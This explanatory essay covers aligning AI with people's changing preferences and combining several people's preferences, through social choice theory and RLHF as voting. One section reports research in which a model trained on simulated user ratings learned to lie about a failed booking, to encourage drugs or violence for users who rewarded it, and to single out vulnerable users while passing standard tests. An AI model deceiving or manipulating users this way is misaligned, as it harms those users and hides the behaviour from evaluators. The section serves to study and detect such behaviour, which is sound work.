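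| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Stay | Often allows only inaction |

A system that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still influence that person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and it keeps using that initial reward, it will pull him back whenever he starts to drift away. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system using his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there.

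Shortening the period over which a system plans can remove the incentive to convert Bob, because the system doesn't count the later rewards. But only a system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, which pleases users immediately and disappoints them later.

ParetoUD, the paper's most cautious proposal, allows influence only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. The agent can't move Viktor, because his present self objects. It also couldn't help someone through therapy they now dislike, no matter how grateful they would be later.

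Three of the notions also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the hospital will send Viktor to the flat by the clinic unless Ana intervenes. Moving is now the default, so the choice under natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD changes from staying to moving, even though his ratings are the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious, but note that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory.

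### What happens when programs learn from approval

A recommender system can learn to influence its users if its training rewards the results of that influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a 2022 analysis by Carroll and colleagues in which such systems gained an incentive to shift users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The evidence came from simulated users, because it is hard to find out what real users would have wanted without the system.

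Short-lived changes can matter too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who opens social media intending to stay five minutes and stays for thirty. If at each moment the person wants to continue, a system scored on momentary satisfaction does very well, even though the person never wanted to spend half an hour there.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy task, some simulated users rewarded encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it.

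The model also learned to target specific users. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from clues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, the first model stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

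These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they give little evidence of how often it does so with real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Most of the manipulation exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. The model came closest to changing users' preferences in a task where they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

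Papers from 2026 disagree about how much training on preferences contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. It also mentions public reports, including one from OpenAI, that attribute worse behaviour to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

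*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. On a test of social flattery, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53% after learning to predict text, 84% after learning to imitate example answers, and 88% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

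The two findings are compatible, since the proof establishes only the conditions under which preference training increases sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' results don't contradict the experiments on user feedback either, because the models they studied weren't learning from their own users' ratings. But the results suggest that removing such ratings from training would leave much of the flattery in place. Flattery can itself change people, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which talking to sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

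### Detecting influence and judging it

To detect influence, a developer needs to know how people's preferences would have developed without the system. The developer can estimate this by giving a random group of users a plain version, such as a feed sorted by date. Suppose the share of users who prefer short videos to long ones rises from 30% to 45% with the recommender and from 30% to 35% without it. The recommender accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. The developer should ask about the same videos each time, because higher satisfaction might otherwise only mean that the videos have improved.

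Averages can hide targeted influence. If a chatbot makes 2% of its users 50 points more favourable to gambling on a 100-point scale and doesn't change anyone else's view, the average rises by only 1 point. Developers therefore also need to look at individual users and vulnerable groups. They can send a model pairs of messages that differ only in a detail about the user, such as how easily they are persuaded, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that these messages should resemble the conversations used in training, since general tests may lack the cues that trigger the manipulation.

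*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, both in each step and in total. The total limit matters because a shift of 1 point a week may pass unnoticed but adds up to 52 points in a year. But the size of a change doesn't show whether it is legitimate. An honest warning about smoking may change what someone wants far more than a lie does. The paper also proposes requiring that people can endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes rest on sound information.

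A person's endorsement of a change afterwards isn't enough to justify it, since Bob endorses his conspiracy theories. Requiring approval beforehand excludes some good changes that people don't expect, but such approval is a better guide when they have thought about who they want to become. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value it a little less, and could do so by spending time with a more light-hearted friend. An assistant that suggested seeing the friend more often would help Giang change in a direction he had chosen.

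Ana can apply a similar standard if she thinks her father should consider the flat by the clinic. She can take him to see it, introduce him to the neighbours and tell him about people who were happy they moved. All of this would still work if he knew why she was doing it, and he could still say no. Hiding the Mill Street listing or exaggerating the danger of the stairs would work only if he didn't find out. Repeating true arguments until he is too tired to resist is harder to classify. If she suspects she has done that, she can keep the Mill Street offer open, stop mentioning the flats for a week, and then ask him again.

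## Combining the known preferences of several people

Viktor's sister, Irena, may share his new home, and their cousin Josip is thinking of joining them. Ana now has to choose for all three. Suppose she knows exactly how each of them ranks the available homes, so she only has to work out how to combine the rankings.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor | Mill Street | Ground-floor flat | Village house |
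| Irena | Ground-floor flat | Village house | Mill Street |
| Josip | Village house | Mill Street | Ground-floor flat |

Ana might decide by majority vote. Viktor and Josip prefer Mill Street to the ground-floor flat, Viktor and Irena prefer the ground-floor flat to the village house, and Irena and Josip prefer the village house to Mill Street. Each home therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If Ana holds a vote between two homes and then another between the winner and the third home, the third home always wins, so she can get any result by choosing the order.

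### What rankings leave out

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever combination of rankings people have.
- **A proper ranking.** The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
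- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting between pairs fails only the second condition. Ana could avoid cycles by giving each home two points for a first place and one for a second, but this scoring violates independence. Every home in the table would get three points. If Josip moved Mill Street to the bottom of his list, the ground-floor flat would gain a point and beat the village house, although nobody had changed how they ranked those two.

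Relaxing the first condition can help in some cases. If the homes differed only in size, and everyone liked a home less the further its size was from their ideal, majority voting among an odd number of people would never produce a cycle. But Ana can't count on people's preferences having such a simple pattern.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose relaxing the independence condition. In an example they take from the economist David Pearce, four children out of five prefer *x* to *y*. Each of the four would get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, while the fifth would die under *x* and be cured under *y*. The children's rankings of *x* and *y* alone seem to favor *x*, because they don't show how much is at stake for each child. Comparing *x* and *y* with other possibilities, such as one of the other children dying, would show this, but independence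 doesn't allow the agent to use those comparisons.

Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow's condition contains two restrictions. The agent can't use people's preferences about options that aren't available, and the ranking of two options can't change when a third becomes available. Amartya Sen questioned the second restriction with the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two.

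Knowing everyone's utility function instead of their ranking doesn't by itself remove the impossibility. The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so we still can't tell from the numbers whether Viktor's gain is larger than Irena's loss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi approached the problem through choices between gambles. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, his papers of 1953 and 1955 didn't clearly belong to either welfare economics or social choice theory, and economists took time to recognise their importance. The 1955 paper contains his aggregation theorem. If each person maximises expected utility, the agent does too, and the agent respects unanimous preferences and unanimous indifference between gambles, then the agent's utility function must have the form

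U = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + a constant

where the *u*s are the people's utility functions and the *w*s are weights. The weights can all be positive if the agent also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

Suppose Viktor cares only whether a flat has a garden, and Irena only whether it has a bath. Ana gives a utility of 0 to a flat with neither, 3 to one with a garden and 2 to one with a bath. The theorem fixes how much she must value a flat with both:

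1. A coin toss between a flat with both and a flat with neither gives Viktor a 50% chance of a garden and Irena a 50% chance of a bath.
2. A coin toss between a flat with only a garden and a flat with only a bath gives them the same chances, so both people are indifferent between the two coin tosses.
3. Ana must therefore be indifferent too. The second toss is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 to her, so the first must be as well, and a flat with both must be worth 5.

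So Ana's utility is 3 for Viktor's garden plus 2 for Irena's bath. The general proof works the same way. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the agent must be too, so the agent's evaluation of a gamble depends only on each person's expected utility. Mixing two gambles averages everyone's expected utility, including the agent's, so the relationship between the agent's expected utility and the others' must be linear. Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways.

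The theorem also rules out Ana preferring the toss in which Viktor and Irena do equally well, even if she thinks it unfair for only one of them to get what they want. Viktor and Irena are each indifferent between the two tosses, so her preference would violate unanimous indifference. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. If Ana valued the garden and the bath equally, this assumption would require her to be indifferent between giving Viktor his garden outright and tossing a coin to decide who gets their wish, though many people would find the coin toss fairer.

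Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that a weighted sum of utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Suppose we can measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and both people are so cautious that their utility is the square root of their welfare.

| | Viktor's welfare | Irena's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
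|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Plan 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, would choose plan 1, but an agent who adds the utilities with equal weights would choose plan 2. The two sums are sure to agree only if everybody is risk-neutral about welfare. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024) explains the objection that nothing in the theorem supports that assumption.

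This matters less to Ana than to a utilitarian, because she is combining preferences and doesn't need the utilities to measure welfare. But she still needs the weights, which the theorem doesn't supply. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds the condition that swapping two people's utilities shouldn't affect the ranking, which makes the weights equal. Equal weights are meaningful only once Ana has put the utility functions on a common scale.

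### Imagining oneself as someone else

Harsanyi himself looked for a common scale by comparing lives as if he were living them. Ana would ask whether she would rather be Viktor on Mill Street, with his knees, friends and tastes, or Irena in the ground-floor flat, with hers. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls preferences between such lives extended preferences, because they rank pairs of a person and an outcome instead of outcomes alone.

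Ana can then use gambles to put the lives on one scale, as she did with her father's flats. Suppose she finds that being Irena has a utility of 0 on Mill Street and 0.8 in the ground-floor flat, while being Viktor has a utility of 1 on Mill Street and 0.6 in the ground-floor flat. Choosing Mill Street would give Viktor 0.4 more but Irena 0.8 less, so Ana should choose the ground-floor flat.

Adler has two main objections to this method. Ana couldn't have some features of other people without ceasing to be Ana, so she can't fully put herself in their place. She might also prefer one life to another for reasons other than how well off each person is. For example, she might rather be a poor honest man than a rich swindler because swindling is wrong, even if she thinks the swindler is better off.

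Harsanyi also assumed that everyone who did the exercise carefully would reach the same ranking. Adler drops this assumption and replaces empathy with sympathy. In his version, Ana asks what she would want for Viktor and for Irena if she cared about each of them, without pretending to be either. Comparisons between people then come from the judgements of many sympathetic observers.

That avoids the puzzle about identity, but it makes the comparisons depend on the observers' views of what makes a life go well. If half of them think Irena would lose more than Viktor would gain and half think the opposite, Ana still doesn't know how to weigh Irena's loss against Viktor's gain.

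### Giving everyone the same range

Ana can avoid judging people's lives by giving each person a utility of 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adding up everyone's utilities for each option. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. She could have used the same zero-one rule for her two hypotheses about her father, but the case for it is better here because Viktor and Irena are real people with equal claims. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an influential set of conditions that lead to this rule.

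Peitler and Schlag derive the rule from conditions closer to Arrow's. Suppose one option is best for Viktor and worst for Irena, and another is the reverse. Swapping the two people turns one option into the other, so an agent who treats people alike and ignores what the options are called must be indifferent between them. Going from worst to best therefore counts exactly as much for Viktor as for Irena. The rule then follows from Harsanyi's theorem. For two people, the proof needs at least eight possible options.

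Their conditions allow two versions, depending on which part of independence the agent relaxes. The first takes each person's best and worst from the available options, and the second takes them from everything possible in that setting. In Pearce's example of the children, if only *x* and *y* are available and the agent uses the first version, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores 1, so the agent lets the fifth child die. If the agent uses the second version and counts each child's death as a possibility, losing one toy in 1,001 lowers a child's utility only slightly, perhaps from 1 to 0.999. Then *y* scores nearly 5 and *x* still scores 4. But the agent has to decide what counts as possible, and can change the answer by adding or leaving out extreme cases.

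Equal ranges can also reverse the advice economists get from adding up money. Peitler and Schlag consider a company that charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, the company would charge $30. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would pay minus what they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students' utility | Adults' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
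| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The utilities are fractions of the surplus each group would have if the product were free. The single price gives consumers more money in total, but relative utilitarianism favours separate prices if there are as many students as adults, and the single price only if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers. Under the single price, the adults could compensate the students out of their gains and leave everyone better off, but in practice they don't.

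Utilities can also be normalised by their sum rather than their range. Researchers in computational social choice often make each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019). This puts people who are easy to please at a disadvantage, because someone who wants only one of ten items gives it a utility of 1, while someone who likes all ten equally gives each 0.1.

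### Bargaining solutions

An agent could instead ask what the people would agree to if they bargained fairly. Suppose Viktor and Irena can divide a 21-day holiday between a lake and the seaside, or stay at home if they can't agree. Viktor enjoys only the days at the lake. Irena enjoys a day at the lake a quarter as much as a day at the seaside. For each of them, staying at home has a utility of 0 and spending all 21 days in their favourite place has a utility of 1.

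In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the plan that maximises the product of two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get. Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of these fractions.

| Rule | Days at lake | Days at seaside | Viktor's utility | Irena's utility | Sum | Product |
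|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash | 14 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.327 |

Relative utilitarianism gives Irena no seaside days. She quite likes the lake, so replacing a seaside day with a lake day always gives Viktor more than it takes from her. If she likes the lake only because Viktor is happy there, the rule also counts his happiness twice, which is one reason to leave out preferences about other people's lives.

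Viktor could lose all his lake days under the same rule if someone added a bad option to the list. Suppose a brochure also offers a crowded holiday camp, which Irena would like no more than staying at home and Viktor would give a utility of −1. Nobody would choose it, but it makes Viktor's range twice as wide, so each lake day counts for half as much. The best plan under the rule is then 21 days at the seaside. Arrow noticed this weakness in 1951, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out. The paper's measure sets each person's range using only options that no other option beats for everyone.

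The holiday camp doesn't affect either bargaining solution, because Viktor would rather stay at home than go there. But under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, he loses if his best option disappears. If the cottage by the lake is free for only 14 days, the most he could get is less than before, and his time there falls from 12 days to just over 9, even though the 12-day plan is still possible. Under Nash's rule, he keeps his 14 days.

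Both bargaining rules give more to people who have better alternatives to an agreement. Suppose that without one, Irena could stay with a friend by the sea, with a utility of 0.4 for her. Both rules then give Viktor only 8.4 days at the lake. That is a sensible forecast of what two people might agree on, but Ana may not think that having a friend by the sea entitles Irena to more of a shared holiday. Irena could also gain by lying. If she claimed to get nothing from the lake and Ana believed her, both rules would split the holiday equally and raise Irena's true utility to 0.625.

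Nash's rule doesn't require Ana to find a common scale, because doubling Irena's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But Peitler and Schlag point out that an agent who maximises expected utility can't follow either bargaining solution. Tossing a coin between 21 days at the lake and 21 at the seaside gives Viktor an expected utility of 0.5 and Irena 0.625. Their product is 0.31, which is higher than the product for either result of the toss (0.25 and 0). Someone who maximises expected utility never values a coin toss above both of its results. People who share Diamond's view that coin tosses can be fair may not see this as a flaw.

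### Agreeing because of different beliefs

Relative utilitarianism and the bargaining solutions all respect unanimous preferences. Doing so can be a mistake when the outcome is uncertain. For example, Viktor and Irena might agree to share a flat because each is certain that the other will soon move out.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel that one of them will not survive. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities after a duel add up to 1 − 5 = −4. They agree to fight only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite interests. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement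 spurious unanimity.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when people's beliefs differ, an agent who maximises expected utility can generally respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one person's preferences and ignoring everyone else's.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the agent to respect unanimity only about options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible results. They prove that the agent's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted combinations of the individuals'. With equal weights, the agent would give each duellist a 50% chance of winning, so each one's expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. The theorem shows that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for anyone else to approve of the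 duel, but it doesn't show that the duel is wrong.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that even agreement on probabilities can mislead if people have private information. Suppose a landlord has renovated one of three flats. Viktor knows that it isn't the first, and Irena knows that it isn't the third. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it's the second, and both would rather take an ordinary flat elsewhere than gamble on the second. If they shared what they knew, they would both be certain that it was the second and might both want it. An agent who knows their beliefs in enough detail to apply the restricted rule can work this out too, and shouldn't defer to their agreement.

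Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. The agent counts a unanimous preference only if one set of beliefs could have led everybody to it. The duel fails this test because each man needs to think he has more than an 83% chance of winning, and they can't both have so high a chance. Suppose instead that Viktor and Irena would each take a flat if the chance of a rent increase were below 50%. He thinks the chance is 10% and she thinks it is 40%. Their shared preference passes the test, because either estimate would lead both of them to take the flat.

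Letting people be vague about the probabilities does not always make it possible to count everyone's preferences. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Suppose Viktor finds a 60% chance of a rent increase most plausible and Irena 61%, though each considers the other's figure almost as good. If their interests are sufficiently independent, an agent who respects every unanimous preference must give one of them no weight. The agent can count everyone only if there is some set of probabilities that they all find most plausible.

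*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers a further requirement, that an agent must not judge one option at least as good as another unless someone in the group does. Under both this condition and the usual one, the agent can respect everyone's preferences only if all the group's members share a single set of probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a weaker principle for cases where the probabilities are known, and finds rules that preserve some kinds of agreement that earlier rules could miss.

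These results apply to an agent who always follows unanimous preferences. In practice, Ana can ask Viktor and Irena why they each want to share a flat. If their reasons can't both be true, she should tell them so before she signs anything.

### Agreeing on a gamble that is sure to turn out worse

Even people who share all their beliefs can agree on something that looks like a mistake. Ex ante Pareto is the rule that an agent should prefer one risky option to another if everyone does before the outcome is known. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that when people have different attitudes to risk, an agent may have to either break this rule or pick an option that is sure to turn out worse than another.

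Suppose a clinic offers Viktor and Irena two joint treatment programmes. The results depend on which of two equally likely virus strains they both have. The table gives the extra months of good health, which we assume are worth the same to both.

| | Strain A | Strain B |
|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | Viktor 9, Irena 4 | Viktor 0, Irena 4 |
| Programme 2 | Viktor 5, Irena 10 | Viktor 5, Irena 0 |

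Suppose Viktor likes taking risks and Irena avoids them. In Buchak's theory, we can give him the risk function r(p) = √p and her r(p) = p². His gamble under programme 1 is then worth √0.5 × 9 = 6.4 months to him, more than the certain 5 he would get under programme 2. Her gamble under programme 2 is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 months to her, less than the certain 4 she would get under programme 1, so both prefer programme 1.

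But programme 2 is better whichever strain they have. With strain A, it gives one of them 10 months and the other 5, compared with 9 and 4. With strain B, it gives 5 and 0, compared with 4 and 0. An agent who treated the two people alike and knew the strain would choose programme 2 in either case. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that the usual objections to following unanimous preferences don't apply here, because Viktor and Irena agree about the odds.

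If the benefits were money, Ana could avoid the dilemma by choosing programme 2 and letting Viktor and Irena swap benefits. Viktor would get 10 or 0 instead of 9 or 0, and Irena would get a certain 5 instead of 4, so both would do better than under programme 1. The dilemma remains for benefits like health, which people can't transfer to each other.

The conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mogensen describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally cautious and equally wealthy, and who value money in the same way. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets.

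| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Let $1m have a utility of 1 and $5m a utility of 2, with r(p) = p² for both people. Afryea values E at 0.99 and F at 1, while Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.02. Both prefer F, although the two gambles pay out the same amounts on every ticket and differ only in who gets which amount. Mogensen concludes that an agent who follows their preference must care about something besides how good the outcomes are.

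*Weighing and aggregating reasons under uncertainty* (2021) presents the choice as a trilemma in which we must give up either ex ante Pareto, or a plausible way of ranking the possible distributions, or the view that people may reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk. Giving up the last would mean using one attitude to risk for everybody, and risk neutrality would avoid the conflict in both tables. But Viktor and Irena might then ask why Ana had imposed a programme that neither of them wanted. Nebel argues that Buchak's method of choosing for society, which gives extra weight to the worst off, sometimes violates unanimous preferences and sometimes guarantees a worse distribution.

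Cibinel would instead question whether welfare is all that makes one outcome better than another. Suppose one medicine will raise one of two patients' welfare from 0 to 10, with an even chance of it being either patient, and leave the other at 0. A second medicine will raise both to 5 for certain. Under ex ante Pareto, the first medicine is better if both patients like risk, and the second is better if both avoid it. Each medicine produces the same welfare levels whatever the patients' attitudes to risk, so those attitudes must affect whether an outcome of 10 and 0 is better than one of 5 and 5.

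That view has awkward consequences too. Cibinel proves that any theory of this kind must either neglect welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitude to risk, even when nothing is uncertain. In the second case, Irena might get the last dose of a reliable painkiller because she dislikes taking risks, which would be strange.

In an earlier article, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Cibinel tried to resolve Blessenohl's dilemma by considering the complaints each person could make about a choice. That approach suits Ana's position because she has to justify her choice to Viktor and Irena separately. If she chose programme 1, she could tell each of them that they got the gamble they preferred. If she chose programme 2 and the virus was strain B, she would have to tell Irena that she had gambled with Irena's health against Irena's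 wishes and that the gamble had failed.

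## Learning from many people's comparisons and reports

Ana knew how Viktor, Irena and Josip ranked the homes before she tried to combine their rankings. A housing association with ten thousand tenants has to learn and combine their preferences at the same time, often from one or two answers per tenant. Companies that train language models have the same problem. They collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function to all the comparisons.

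Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Developers ask many people to pick the better of two answers to the same request.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. They assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the scores, as in Bradley and Terry's formula.
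3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The second step treats people as interchangeable. If 60% prefer one answer and 40% the other, the formula models the split as noise, as if one careless person had made every choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user".

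### Pooling as a vote

Suppose the association has an empty shop and could turn it into a café (A), a laundry (B) or a bicycle store (C). Sixty percent of the tenants rank these A, B, C. The other 40% live above the shop and dread the noise of a café, so they rank them B, C, A. Each tenant compares one pair, chosen at random.

| | Wins against café | Wins against laundry | Wins against bicycle store | Average |
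|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: café | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: laundry | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: bicycle store | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The café beats each rival by 60 to 40, but a reward model fitted to these answers gives the laundry the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooling comparisons in this way ranks options by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, the same voting rule that Ana could have used for the three homes, with two points for a first place and one for a second.

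No three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table. The best-fitting scores are 1.24 for the café, 1.55 for the laundry and 0 for the bicycle store, and they get every single comparison wrong:

| | Actual | Predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Café preferred to laundry | 60% | 42% |
| Café preferred to bicycle store | 60% | 78% |
| Laundry preferred to bicycle store | 100% | 82% |

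The café's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% still average 60%, which matches its actual average. Halpern and colleagues show why the averages always match. At the best fit, no small change in an option's score can improve the fit, and this is true only if the option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual averages.

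The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any option any score. The result also depends on which options people compare. All the tenants prefer the laundry to the bicycle store, so the association has no reason to build the store, but leaving it out of the survey would make the café win.

Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. Suppose the association adds three more versions of the laundry that differ only in opening hours, and tenants are evenly split between any two of them. Each laundry now has an average win rate of (40% + 3 × 50% + 100%) ÷ 5 = 58%, so the café wins with 60%. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

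Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which picks the option that beats the most rivals. The café wins because it beats two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind contains a rule for collective decisions, even if its designers didn't intend one.

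The third step of training can magnify small differences in score. In the simplest model, this step multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(strength × score), where the strength is how hard the developers push for high scores. If two answers scoring 1.55 and 1.24 were equally likely initially, the first becomes 1.4 times as likely as the second at a strength of 1, and about 21 times as likely at a strength of 10.

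### What comparisons leave out

The association might not mind that the laundry wins, since nobody ranks it last. But whether it is a good compromise depends on how much tenants care, and their rankings don't show this. Here are two sets of utilities that both fit the rankings:

| | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First set** | | | |
| Café | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Laundry | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
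| Bicycle store | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Second set** | | | |
| Café | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Laundry | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Bicycle store | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

With the first set, the majority like the laundry almost as much as the café, so the laundry is clearly the better choice. With the second, most tenants would hardly use the laundry and the people upstairs would find the café tolerable, so the café is better. These averages require a common scale, but using the zero-one rule to set it would not remove the difficulty, because the café would still have the higher average with the second set, 0.6 to 0.46.

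Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

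Pooling tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences like those of the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, since it may be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

**Distortion** measures how much a method can lose by missing the strength of people's preferences. It is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any choice could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. With the second set of utilities, choosing the laundry gives 0.46 when 0.92 was possible, a ratio of 2. If people always pick the option they prefer, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit, because the tenants who put the laundry first might hardly care about any of the proposals.

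Gölz and colleagues obtain better results by assuming that people follow the noisy choice model. They give every option a utility between 0 and 1 and everyone the same noise parameter β. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The limit is higher when people make fewer mistakes, since mistakes reveal strength of preference, as they did with Viktor's train trips.

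An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of tenants give a playground a utility of 1 and all other proposals 0. The rest give the playground 0 and every other proposal 0.1. The first group picks the playground over a rival 99% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, so the playground wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other proposals also split the tenants evenly. The playground's average utility is 0.2 and that of every other proposal is 0.08, but the association sees only comparison results that are almost evenly split.

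Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion at β = 5 is at most 6.4, and that for large β it is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that people would like at least as well as any other mixture, rather than giving each answer a score. If one option beats every rival, as the café does, Nash learning always picks it. For the three homes that Ana's relatives ranked in a circle, it would pick each a third of the time.

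The gap is much wider when developers also keep the language model's answers close to what they were before tuning. The distortion of the usual method can then grow exponentially with β, but the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. The bad cases arise when most comparisons involve an answer that the tuned model can hardly ever give. The scores then fit those comparisons at the expense of those between answers the model can realistically give.

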